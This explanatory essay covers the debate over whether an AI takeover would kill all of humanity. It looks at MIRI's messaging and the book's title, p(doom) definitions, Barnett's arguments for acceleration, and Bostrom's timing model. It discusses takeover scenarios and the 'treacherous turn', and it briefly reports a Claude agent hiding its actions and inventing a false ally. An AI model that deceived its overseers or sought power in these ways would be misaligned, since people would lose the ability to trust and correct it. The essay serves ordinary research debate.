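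He also said he meant the claim that everyone would die. He had given the question limited attention, but he saw no plausible future for humanity that did not involve something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. Aliens might later restore people from stored copies, or someone might simulate them, but he regarded these as exotic afterlives. Most people believe in some kind of afterlife, and they still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

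This is a good answer for stored copies. In ordinary English, a person whose body will burn can be said to die, even if a copy of their brain might later wake up in an alien zoo. Greenblatt agrees that "killing everyone" can be a fair description even if the AI keeps some brain scans to sell.

But the answer does not cover people who go on living in their own bodies with a small share of the universe. Soares accepted that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought this outcome unlikely. The commenter thanked him for the clarification and said the remaining objections were about the facts. An AI could easily spare the resources to give survivors advanced technology and room beyond the solar system, and it might have reasons to do so even if it did not care about them.

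The exchange therefore did a lot to answer the suspicion that Soares did not believe his own claim, but less to show that he had good grounds for it. When the commenter asked whether he had checked the claim carefully, Soares said he had not thought about it in great depth because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful.

Soares also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Many say they do, but he guessed that they would see their mistake if they thought about it. Even if he is right, people deciding today whether to support a ban on superintelligence need accurate information about the things they care about now.

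On another occasion, Soares said he was "somewhat persuaded" that it could be misleading not to mention that an AI or aliens might store people's minds and run them later. The September 2024 post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* still described Soares's disagreement with Christiano as unresolved and asked for a more explicit debate.

### MIRI's promise to be blunt

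Several people told Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications and wrote its 2024 strategy, that the institute should be more diplomatic and save up its credibility. Duleba replied that many other groups were already doing this, that audiences discount political speech, and that only "the full unvarnished message" would move governments to take drastic action.

Greenblatt suggested that MIRI say AI would kill a high fraction of humanity, if that was what it believed. Otherwise, MIRI could keep saying that everyone would die, but properly defend the claim against arguments that AIs might spare people because of slight care or trade. Later in the thread, Greenblatt proposed a shorter message, "AIs might violently take over the world", and one participant promised to try using it instead of "kill everyone".

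Duleba thought the shorter version sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans could still band together and overthrow the robots, whereas MIRI wanted to convey a total loss of control. MIRI's longer documents might mention aliens who buy brain scans, but Duleba did not expect audiences to find that reassuring and did not want to spend "weirdness points" on it. Duleba also thought it implausible that AIs would keep people physically alive, because whatever an AI wanted, there would almost certainly be a better way to get it than running "Matrix-like human body farms".

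One critic pointed out that this refuted a claim nobody had made, since Christiano and Greenblatt rely on an AI caring slightly about humans and on trade, not on humans being useful to it. The critic also noted that the organisation had just refused to hold back to protect its credibility, but was now worrying about sounding too weird. Yudkowsky had once said that he mentions the sale of stored humans to aliens but avoids "any weirdness that I don't expect Earthlings to think about validly". The critic saw this as withholding information from people because they might reason badly about it, which a "straight shooter" would not do.

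The participants discussed what a speaker may leave out of a short message. Greenblatt favoured "onion honesty", which allows a speaker to simplify if the simple version gives listeners more accurate beliefs. A message fails this test if listeners would be surprised to learn what it left out. The critic thought this test was too easy to pass, because a clever speaker could pass it and still choose facts to steer people towards a decision.

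Another participant compared two things people might mean when they say an AI may not kill everyone. In one, the AI keeps a few brain scans on a hard drive to trade with aliens. In the other, part of humanity dies in a violent coup and the rest live fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. The participant said the average person would find the first much more alarming, "and not necessarily for bad reasons". Under either standard, it seems safe to leave out the sale of brain scans to aliens, but not a substantial chance that people live on.

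People in the thread kept confusing two futures in which some humans survive. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, expected most reasonable people to treat "some humans survive as brain scans that may suffer arbitrary cruelties" as equivalent to everyone dying, or worse. Habryka agreed about tortured copies but said that Greenblatt was describing something else, in which humans get a solar system or two and decent lives. One longtermist considered even that an utter loss, because humanity would give up about 10²³ times what it kept. The reply was that "all the stars explode" and "Earth explodes" still feel very different.

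MIRI's staff and Greenblatt disagreed less about how confident someone should be before saying that AI will kill everyone than about whether the claim was true. One staff member would not feel comfortable saying "AI is going to kill everyone" if there were even a 10 per cent chance that humanity would get a small future on an asteroid, in a zoo or around a star. Greenblatt thought the statement was honest for anyone who put the chance of everyone dying above 75 per cent, but doubted that Soares and Yudkowsky were that confident, partly because of conversations with Soares. Other participants would have been very surprised if the two were not that confident.

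Under either rule, someone who shares Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of a 25 per cent chance of extinction if AI takes over should not tell the public that everyone would die, but someone who puts the chance of survival below 1 per cent may. Repeating the claim because MIRI makes it is harder to justify.

The staff member also worried that arguing mainly about extinction while caring even more about the fate of the galaxies could lead MIRI to deceive people in future. In the staff member's view, MIRI should change its message if it came to expect that AIs would waste the universe but leave people alive, even if the new message was less forceful.

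Greenblatt had already made the same complaint to a writer who used the word "notkilleveryoneism", a nickname for work on preventing AI from killing everyone. Greenblatt compared this to describing an effort to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining power as preventing him from killing everyone in the United States. People who described it that way would have to admit, if asked, that they didn't really expect him to do so and were worried about a catastrophic war and about bad people holding power. The writer changed "AI killing all humans" to "the possibility of AI killing all humans".

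### The title of the 2025 book

The strategy had promised a short, powerful book for general audiences, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Mounk's introduction to his interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* includes the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, but the interview's headline uses the more cautious "could".

The title claims that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it and that the AI will then kill everyone. If *t* is the chance of a takeover once someone builds superintelligence, and *e* is the chance that everyone dies in a takeover, the probability that the title is right is *t* × *e*. On Nesov's estimates, *t* is close to 100 per cent but *e* is only 10 to 30 per cent, so the title is probably wrong. It is also probably wrong if *t* is 20 per cent and *e* is 100 per cent, because a takeover is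 then unlikely.

Most of the more hopeful critics attack the first claim. In the 2024 thread, Barnett put the chance of doom this century below 20 per cent, and took MIRI's estimate to be above 80 per cent. He doubted that one AI would suddenly become almost all-powerful, or that it would care nothing for people after training on human data. Another optimist divided the argument for doom into five stages, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get a low number. A critic replied that five stages at 90 per cent each still give 59 per cent, and that five at 80 per cent give about 33 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, because anyone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. By the same arithmetic, someone who says flatly that everyone dies must be very confident about every stage.

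People can fully share the book's fear of takeover and still reject the second claim. One commenter considered the worst case, in which an AI with almost totally alien goals had taken full control, and put the chance that "we all die" would be a good description at only 25 to 50 per cent. That estimate included some futures in which a tiny fraction of humanity survived without any real say. The commenter thought the AI might keep people alive because of trade or slight kindness.

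The book's online supplement uses its argument about broken promises to counter the hope that an AI would spare humans as part of a trade. Soares had earlier countered the hope that an AI would spare them out of kindness, arguing that making an AI care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Christiano disputes Soares's argument, and neither argument shows that survival is unlikely enough to justify a title that leaves it out.

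Other reviewers cared more about how persuasive the book was and what it proposed. In *JDP Reviews IABIED*, jdp didn't think it was a good book for its stated purposes, but liked it more by the end because it dropped almost all of an older rhetoric that jdp blamed for holding back alignment research. For instance, the book never uses the word "paperclip", although Yudkowsky's circle had long used an AI that turns everything into paperclips as its standard example of a disaster.

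*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to the book, describes a reviewer called Nomads Vagabonds who in effect endorsed the book's first two parts but strongly opposed the policies in the third. The reviewer argued that people who believe the apocalypse is coming should compromise and propose measures politicians could accept, since even a 1 per cent reduction in risk is worth having. The round-up replies that compromise makes sense only if the acceptable measures improve humanity's chances enough to justify giving up on stronger ones.

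This dispute depends mainly on the first half of the title. If only a worldwide halt can prevent a takeover, weaker measures will fail to prevent one, whether or not people would survive it. Those measures might still make a takeover less deadly, but a reader who takes "everyone dies" literally has no reason to support them for that purpose.

### What a low "p(doom)" leaves out

People in AI often give their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a disaster, without saying which disaster they mean. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* had assumed that nearly everyone in the field thought extinction was by far the most likely result of unaligned AI. The reader learned otherwise from the comments and asked whether "P(doom)" meant unaligned AI, everyone dying, or bad outcomes in general.

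In 2023, Christiano put p(doom) at 11 per cent if doom means that most people die because of an AI takeover, but at 46 per cent if it means that humanity irreversibly spoils its future.

In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, from July 2025, Nesov complains that people take a low chance of doom to mean a low chance of existential catastrophe. If AIs left humanity the solar system and took everything else within reach, many people would not call it doom, but it would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Someone could therefore consistently put p(doom) at 20 per cent and the chance of existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 per cent.

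The title refers to a motte-and-bailey argument, named after a type of castle, in which someone wants people to accept a bold claim (the bailey) but retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged. Nesov gives the example of Ben Mann of Anthropic, who said in an interview that his probability of existential risk was between 0 and 10 per cent. That is a common enough view if Mann meant extinction, but if he meant existential risk as Bostrom defines it, Nesov finds the view unusual and cannot see how anyone could defend it.

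The ambiguity can also make people sound more worried about extinction than they are. Someone who counts even moderate disempowerment as doom may announce a very high p(doom) while putting the probability of extinction at only 50 per cent. Advocates of faster AI development can exploit the confusion too.

Several readers thought *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* made the problem worse by insisting on Bostrom's definition. One found it absurd to put losing galaxies that nobody has yet in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. When people call a war existential for a country, they mean it might destroy the country, and they would think it dishonest to say this of a war that only limited its growth. Another reader said a future with 1 per cent of humanity's potential would still be unbelievably good, and counted only losses above about 99.999 per cent as existential.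 A third thought "doom" might cover a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, which could make someone's p(doom) higher than their probability of existential catastrophe.

Nesov proposes dropping the word "doom", giving separate probabilities for extinction and existential catastrophe, and saying what one expects about permanent disempowerment. This would help researchers compare forecasts. A politician with one minute to listen needs something shorter, but a short statement can still be clear. Christiano's forecast, for instance, is that there is about a one in five chance that AIs take over, and an even chance that most people die if they do.

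### Simplicity, complacency and lost credibility

The best argument for saying "everyone dies" is that newcomers understand it at once. In the MIRI thread, one participant thought a more complicated message would put people off, and that the difference between killing everyone and keeping a few people for arcane purposes should not matter to them. Another thought newcomers would want to know above all that literal extinction was a real possibility, and that they would not stop worrying if they heard that AIs might later simulate them as pets for one day every billion years.

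Partial survival is also harder to picture than extinction. When Greenblatt described a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths, a reader could imagine an industrial accident that killed millions or a superintelligence that killed nearly everyone, but not much in between. Besides war and environmental ruin, Greenblatt suggested that an AI might kill part of a population it already ruled because they threatened its control. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that such disasters would kill around a billion people. A disaster that killed the same fraction of humanity as the Second World War would kill about 300 million.

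Some people also worry that the prospect of survival will make listeners complacent, and the thread gives a small example. After Greenblatt put the chance of everyone dying in a takeover below 50 per cent, a reader protested that even 5 per cent would be worrying. Greenblatt had to explain that the point was honest messaging and that people should still be worried. If a regular reader of the debate can mistake a correction for reassurance, members of the public probably will too. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter who sided with Soares complained that people rely on helpful aliens once they have lost hope of solving the problem themselves. That is a good reason not to plan around rescue, but it does not make rescue less likely.

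Greenblatt warned that reasonable people will ask whether AIs really would kill everyone, and that MIRI had not seriously answered the best objections. He argued that the more MIRI made claims it would not defend, the more its potential allies would have to distance themselves from it. Barnett complained that MIRI's theory made no new predictions anyone could check before the disaster. One of MIRI's defenders found this frustrating. MIRI had said for years that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, the defender argued, and most people had denied both claims but now accepted the first and called the second unfalsifiable.

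The claim that an AI takeover would kill everyone can't be directly disproved before a takeover happens, but an opponent can discredit it by showing that survival is plausible. Listeners who heard only "everyone dies" may then conclude that takeover is nothing to fear. A failed AI attack that killed a million people and left the rest alive could have a similar effect, even though it would be strong evidence that the danger was real. A warning that takeover could kill billions, and might kill everyone, would remain credible in either case.

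The available evidence about how audiences respond does not settle which message works better. A critic in the MIRI thread predicted that people would dismiss talk of apocalypse as they dismiss doomsday cults, and advised starting from concerns they already have, such as copyright and jobs. One campaigner tried something similar. The organisers of a Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, with about 80,000 members, shared the campaign's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention, and the campaigner concluded that the threat of extinction should always come first.

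In one survey, 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This suggests that most people will take extinction seriously when it is described as a risk, but not that they need to be told it is certain. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI cited the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its publicity as some evidence that the organization could succeed at unfamiliar kinds of work. Even if the book succeeded, that would not show whether its title persuaded more people than a less absolute one would have. To find out, someone would have to give similar groups the two messages, then test what they believed and supported after hearing the best objections.

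Christiano's warnings in the autumn of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether warnings can get attention without saying that everyone would die. They made headlines, but his seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit probably had a lot to do with that.

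## How advocates of faster AI development use the prospect of survival

Advocates of faster AI development rarely argue that AI companies have less reason to slow down if a takeover would probably leave survivors. Their optimism rests on other claims. Yudkowsky attributes to effective accelerationists the belief that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because space is so large. Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who compared humanity's loss of power to the decline of the aristocracy, expects AIs to gain power peacefully and people to prosper. He thinks AIs might instead seize power by force, but considers the risk low enough to accept for the lives that faster medical progress would save.

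Only the claim about space concerns what an AI would do with people after defeating them. Barnett's claims are mainly about how AIs will come to power, and they could be true even if every violent takeover killed everyone.

### The size of space

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a mostly online movement that wants companies to build more powerful AI as fast as they can. Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers. Accelerationists usually argue that new technology and economic growth have improved almost every measure of human welfare, and they expect AI to do the same. Some go further and see the growth of intelligence as the will of the universe.

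Neither argument relies on people surviving a takeover. People who trust the historical record don't expect a takeover, and those who value the growth of intelligence above all else may not mind one. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns of a similar attitude among utilitarians at AI companies, who might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

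The historical argument also leaves out those who lacked the new technology. Colonised peoples often suffered terribly when they met invaders with better weapons, and farm animals have gained little from human progress. If AIs became far more capable than people, humanity as a whole would be on the weaker side for the first time.

Yudkowsky directed his comparison with Bernard Arnault at the claim that an AI would spare the Earth because space is large. That claim is hard to find in accelerationists' own words, but Kornetzke (2026), who also fears superintelligence, makes a version of it in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*. Even if an AI had goals incompatible with humanity's and saw people as a threat because they could switch it off, Kornetzke doesn't see why it would have to exterminate them. It could negotiate with people, manipulate them, deter them or make itself indispensable.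 It could also leave, since the Earth contains only a tiny part of the solar system's matter and energy.

Several of these options are takeovers or lead to one. An AI that had manipulated humanity into obedience, or made itself impossible to control, would have taken power even if nobody died. To leave Earth, an AI would first need factories, power plants and rockets here, and Greenblatt expects this early industrial expansion to be one of the main causes of death. The size of space is a good reason to think an AI would eventually give up little by sparing people, but it does not protect them while the AI is still building on Earth.

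### Barnett's peaceful handover

Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, before they founded Mechanize in 2025. The company builds virtual environments, tests and training data that teach AI agents to do complex work. Its founders said they were aiming for the "full automation of the economy", according to eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*. By September 2026 Google had completed a deal for the company's talent, as Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports, citing Business Insider. People who sell tools for automating work have an interest in faster progress. But Barnett set out much of his case before Mechanize existed, when GPT-4 was still a leading model, so he probably did not invent it to defend the company.

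Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Much of the writing on AI risk describes such a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Barnett instead expects AIs with goals of their own to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. People would gain from this trade too, because larger and more specialised economies produce more. In a conversation for Epoch AI, he and Erdil wanted to replace stories of utopia or doom with an account of economic forces and many separate agents.

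Barnett compares AIs to genetically engineered people. If scientists created humans much cleverer than the rest, he would expect them to work within existing institutions rather than overthrow the government. But such people would grow up in human families and depend on human doctors and farmers, and there would be few of them at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI, and those copies may coordinate much more easily.

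The comparison also assumes that AIs would keep respecting human property once they no longer needed to. They might do so to avoid weakening the property law they needed for dealing with one another. This is a serious consideration, but societies have often enforced property law among their own members while taking land from outsiders, as European settlers in North America did for centuries.

In November 2025, replying to a reader who thought he had changed his mind about takeover, Barnett said he should have separated violent from peaceful disempowerment. He considers it wrong for AIs to take power by force against the wishes of human society. He thinks a peaceful transfer, in which humans willingly give power to AIs through legal and economic processes, will "likely be morally good, or at least morally neutral", and he hopes his own work will help bring it about.

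Greenblatt makes a similar distinction by not counting it as takeover when AIs gain power through deals they largely honour. Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die therefore does not apply to the future Barnett hopes for. Barnett's optimism about that future is also no reason to think people would survive an AI that seized power.

Every firm that replaces its managers with AIs may do so "willingly" even though humanity as a whole never chooses the result. A peaceful handover may also not stay peaceful. Once AIs run the economy, the police and the armed forces, people can't easily resist if the AIs later break the law. Barnett's distinction describes how AIs gain power, but the survivors' prospects also depend on the AIs' goals.

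### Losing farmland by lawful means

One reader asked Barnett about a future in which AIs break no laws and use no violence, but many people become unable to provide for themselves over a few months or years, for instance because AIs buy up farmland and use it for something else. The reader also thought Barnett put too much faith in the laws and economic habits of the 20th and 21st centuries, and wondered how most people would earn a living once AIs did all the mental work.

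Barnett agreed that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, and said it would be just as bad if humans did. He thinks this outcome is unlikely because automation will create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be very easy. People could live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, interest, dividends or the sale of assets. Some could still earn wages in jobs where customers prefer a human, perhaps childcare.

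Arithmetic supports the part about abundance, since the human share of the economy can shrink without making anyone poor. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the human share of income fell to one per cent, people would together have as much income as they have now. With the same share and thousandfold growth, they would have ten times as much.

However, the income would not automatically reach everyone. Interest, dividends and asset sales help people who already own something, and billions of people own very little. Most of them would need welfare payments or charity. Governments pay for welfare today partly because voters can remove them, and humans might lose that power after a peaceful handover. People without property would then depend on the goodwill of AIs, or on laws that AIs had chosen to keep. Supporting them would take a tiny fraction of such a rich economy's output, so the question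 is again whether AIs would care about people even slightly, which Christiano and Soares dispute.

Land is a further problem because growth does not create more of it. If AIs could earn far more by covering a field with solar panels than a farmer could by growing wheat on it, food prices might rise even while most other things became cheap. Landowners would do very well, but everyone else would need incomes that kept up with food prices, or new ways to grow food on much less land. Advanced AI could probably supply those farming methods, so Barnett may be right about what is technically possible, but his answer still depends on someone with power wanting to feed people who have nothing to sell.

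### Medicine for people alive today

In January 2026 Barnett argued for acceleration on the grounds that it would give billions of people now alive better medicine, higher incomes and a greater variety of products. He gives little weight to the far future because nobody can predict it. He points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that no one would accept a devastating war just because someone calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

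Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because the future could contain more than 10²³ human lives. Barnett answers that this reasoning works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AIs that killed everyone would presumably build their own civilisation. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, and he thinks people should weigh it against the lives AI could save rather than against every life that might ever exist.

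Barnett adds that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. Yudkowsky, for example, has described an AI that quickly develops machines as sophisticated as living cells. The same machines might cure ageing. The possible benefits are therefore as extraordinary as the possible harms, but they may not be equally likely, because a cure requires the AI to want to help.

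He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die. At the current death rate the figure is closer to 600 million, and even excellent medicine would not save all of them. His objection to the ten-year delay would still hold with a lower figure, since one per cent of humanity is only about 82 million people.

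A reader of the essay suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett thinks this would lose most of the benefit. He argues that medical progress depends on the rest of the economy, and that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose agents to help most because they can do many kinds of work, and he accepts that their usefulness also makes them dangerous.

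Other critics objected when Barnett said that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of people. One argued that a regulator who delays a cure fails to prevent a death, but the disease causes it. Barnett compared a government that stops AI companies by force to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The comparison works best if the operation endangers only the patient. Another commenter observed that rapid AI development could also harm people alive today, through mass unemployment, concentrated power or death in a takeover.

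While discussing a 2026 paper in which Bostrom models when to launch superintelligence, Barnett admitted that his case "depends in large part on the risk being low". He added that he would reject the longtermist argument for delay even if he thought the risk were higher.

He thinks the risk is low mainly because he doubts that any AI could carry out a violent takeover and thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy, rather than because he expects AIs to spare people afterward. GPT-4 struck him as more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans, and models have since become better at doing what their users want. He sees no evidence that this good behaviour is an elaborate deception. However, in the incident Christiano described, a Claude agent hid its actions and invented a false ally, which is at least evidence that a model will deceive people to complete a task.

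Barnett also expects people to use each generation of aligned AIs to help align a slightly smarter one, since judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it. A reader pointed out that by this reasoning GPT-2, a much weaker model, should be able to supervise GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. Researchers had tried something similar, and according to the reader it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. Today's models might be better supervisors than the much weaker ones in that experiment, but the result shows that the method is not guaranteed to work.

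### Erdil's debate with Kokotajlo

Barnett's co-founder Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly doubts that superintelligence will come soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

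They disagree about how strong the feedback loop Christiano describes between better AIs and better AI research would be if the supply of chips and data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to expect ten years of progress in six months any time soon. His median date for full automation is 2040, which seems considerably closer than he expected when Mechanize launched and Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades".

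Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but Patel reports that both men considered the situation serious enough to require a sensible plan, and thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. They disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. If Erdil is right about the timing, a pause now might be premature because researchers will have years to study better systems first. This argument is separate from the claim that people would survive a takeover.

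Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down even though he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone within a few years. When Patel introduced him in their conversation as someone who thinks that outcome is likely, Kokotajlo corrected him. He wants the slowdown because he thinks that without a substantial one, humans will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be in charge.

### From "probably not extinct" to "go faster"

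Advocates of faster AI development rarely appeal directly to Christiano or Greenblatt. In his fullest defenses of acceleration, Barnett discusses Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Chad Jones, but does not use Christiano's or Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would survive a takeover. When he compares the deaths AI might cause with those it might prevent, he assumes that a catastrophe kills all eight billion people. Greenblatt's lower estimate of deaths would help his case, because a takeover that kills half as many people does half as much harm to those now alive.

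In an earlier post, Barnett asked why utilitarians did not favour acceleration, since conscious AIs might have lives as valuable as human ones. In the discussion, a reader recalled Christiano's proposal that, if alignment fails, developers should at least try to make the AI a good successor to humanity. But Christiano distinguishes an AI that can suffer or be happy from one whose goals are worth achieving, and thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the AI's goals. He offered the proposal as a backup plan, and it does not support faster development.

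Someone could still use these researchers' numbers to argue for acceleration. In a 2025 essay, Barnett suggested that people who put the risk of extinction from AI below about 15 per cent would be sensible to favour acceleration for their own sake, since AI could greatly extend their lives. Shlegeris gives a 35 per cent chance of takeover within ten years. If every takeover killed everyone, the risk of extinction would also be 35 per cent, far above Barnett's threshold. But Greenblatt estimates that only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, which would lower the risk to about 9 per cent and make acceleration sensible by Barnett's reasoning.

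The argument fails because a person can die in a takeover that other people survive. If half of humanity would die, as Greenblatt estimates, the average person's risk of dying is 17.5 per cent, which is back above the threshold. Anyone who cares about their own survival should compare the medical benefits with this figure rather than with the chance that everyone dies.

Even if far fewer people died than Greenblatt expects, an advocate of acceleration would still have to show that the survivors would do well. An AI that kept people alive could probably cure their diseases with almost no extra resources, so some survivors might live longer and more comfortably than people do now. Others might live in shelters on a ruined planet, or under AIs that had altered them against their will. Christiano and Greenblatt do not rule out a pleasant outcome, but neither thinks anyone should count on it.

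The advocate must also believe that human control matters little. Barnett comes closest to this when he argues that preferring a human future to an AI one is usually a prejudice in favour of one's own species. He compares sharing the future with AIs to leaving it to children who may not share their parents' values. A critic replied that he was assuming AI civilisation would be as valuable as human civilisation and asking everyone else to disprove it. Barnett said the uncertainty was symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might also be better. Even if he is right about that, people now alive may object to losing the power to govern themselves. Barnett also objects when AIs take that power by force, so his view does not support the belief that human control matters little in the case of a violent takeover.

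Finally, faster development makes sense only if slowing down would do too little to reduce the risk. Barnett thinks it would do very little. Planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to become safer in the same way. One reader agreed about learning from use but asked why this favoured going faster, since people find it harder to adapt to sudden changes than to gradual ones.

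This method also requires that people can still correct mistakes after a failure. When an airliner crashes, investigators can examine the wreckage and regulators can ground every plane of the same type. The survivors of an AI takeover might understand what had gone wrong but have no power to fix it.

Some advocates reply that waiting is itself dangerous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once posted that without AI people would just be waiting for an asteroid to hit them. Critics answered that humanity could spend tens of thousands of years building AI carefully and still be in more danger from the AI than from asteroids. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are better examples, because they could happen much sooner and a superintelligence might prevent them. An advocate who cites these dangers would need to show that they would probably kill more people during a delay than the delay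 would save from a takeover.

Greenblatt and Christiano both think that effort and caution can make takeover much less likely. Patel summarises Christiano as saying that better ways of grading AIs' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. Christiano wants a pause in improving algorithms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes as lasting until both security and alignment are ready. People could keep using existing models during the pause, so society could go on learning from them in the way Barnett recommends.

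## How much takeover risk a year of delay is worth

Greenblatt and Levin both think the death toll of a takeover should affect few decisions, but it could affect how long to pause AI development. A pause could prevent a takeover but delay life-saving medicine. The more people who would survive a takeover, the fewer lives the pause would save.

### Bostrom's go/no-go condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences. These include several of Greenblatt's reasons for expecting survivors.

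In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, people live another 40 years on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence goes well, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

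(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

One reader took this to mean that a risk of up to 97 per cent was acceptable. Bostrom rejected that reading in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The condition covers only whether launching would raise life expectancy under his assumptions, and it leaves out people's attitudes to risk and how the gains and losses are distributed. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though their life expectancy would stay the same.

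The 97 per cent limit depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years, a figure Bostrom says he picked "somewhat arbitrarily". If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. One reader doubted that everyone would get the treatment and considered a case in which only about 3,000 billionaires did. In that case, the average gain would be about four hours of life per person, and launching would raise average life expectancy only if the risk of killing everyone was below about one in 80,000.

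Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year also lowers the limit, from 97 to 44 per cent. At that rate, a year of life a decade from now is worth about a quarter less than a year now. An average of 40 more years is then worth about 18 years of life today, and an average of 1,400 more is worth only about 33. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72 per cent.

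The best choice also differs between people. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with five years left gains on average if the risk is below 80 per cent, but a person with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

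### What changes if some people survive

Bostrom defines *x* in the main text as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and adds in a footnote that it could more generally be the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. He also writes that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", because such an AI might not kill everyone. He cites Katja Grace, Christiano and Greenblatt on this point. He is unusual in using the prospect of survivors to argue for launching soon.

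The footnote assumes that everyone who doesn't die lives another 1,400 years. That is reasonable if superintelligence goes well, but AIs that had seized power might let people live and give them no new medicine. Bostrom doesn't calculate this case, but it needs only a small change to his condition. If *q* is the probability of takeover, *s* is the share of people who survive one and *L* is how long the survivors then live on average, launching raises life expectancy when

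(1 − *q*) × 1,400 + *q* × *s* × *L* > 40.

If half of humanity survives a takeover and lives another 40 years, the limit on *q* rises only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. If the survivors also get 1,400 years, there is no limit, because even a certain takeover would leave the average person with 700 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. The same is true whenever the survivors live more than 80 years on average.

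The table gives the highest probability of takeover at which launching still raises life expectancy. The first-column figures for 1,400 and 60 years come from Bostrom, and the rest follow from the extended condition.

| Remaining life expectancy if superintelligence goes well | Everyone dies in a takeover | Half survive, with no extra years | Half survive, with the same extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
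| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | No limit |
| 1,400 years, discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 61% | 88% |
| 100 years | 60% | 75% | No limit |
| 60 years | 33% | 50% | 67% |

If superintelligence offers 1,400 undiscounted years, the limit on acceptable takeover risk is already so high that survivors hardly raise it unless they get the long lives too. The number of survivors matters much more when the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence offers 60 years, the survival of half of humanity raises the limit from 33 per cent to between 50 and 67 per cent, depending on whether the survivors also get the longer lives.

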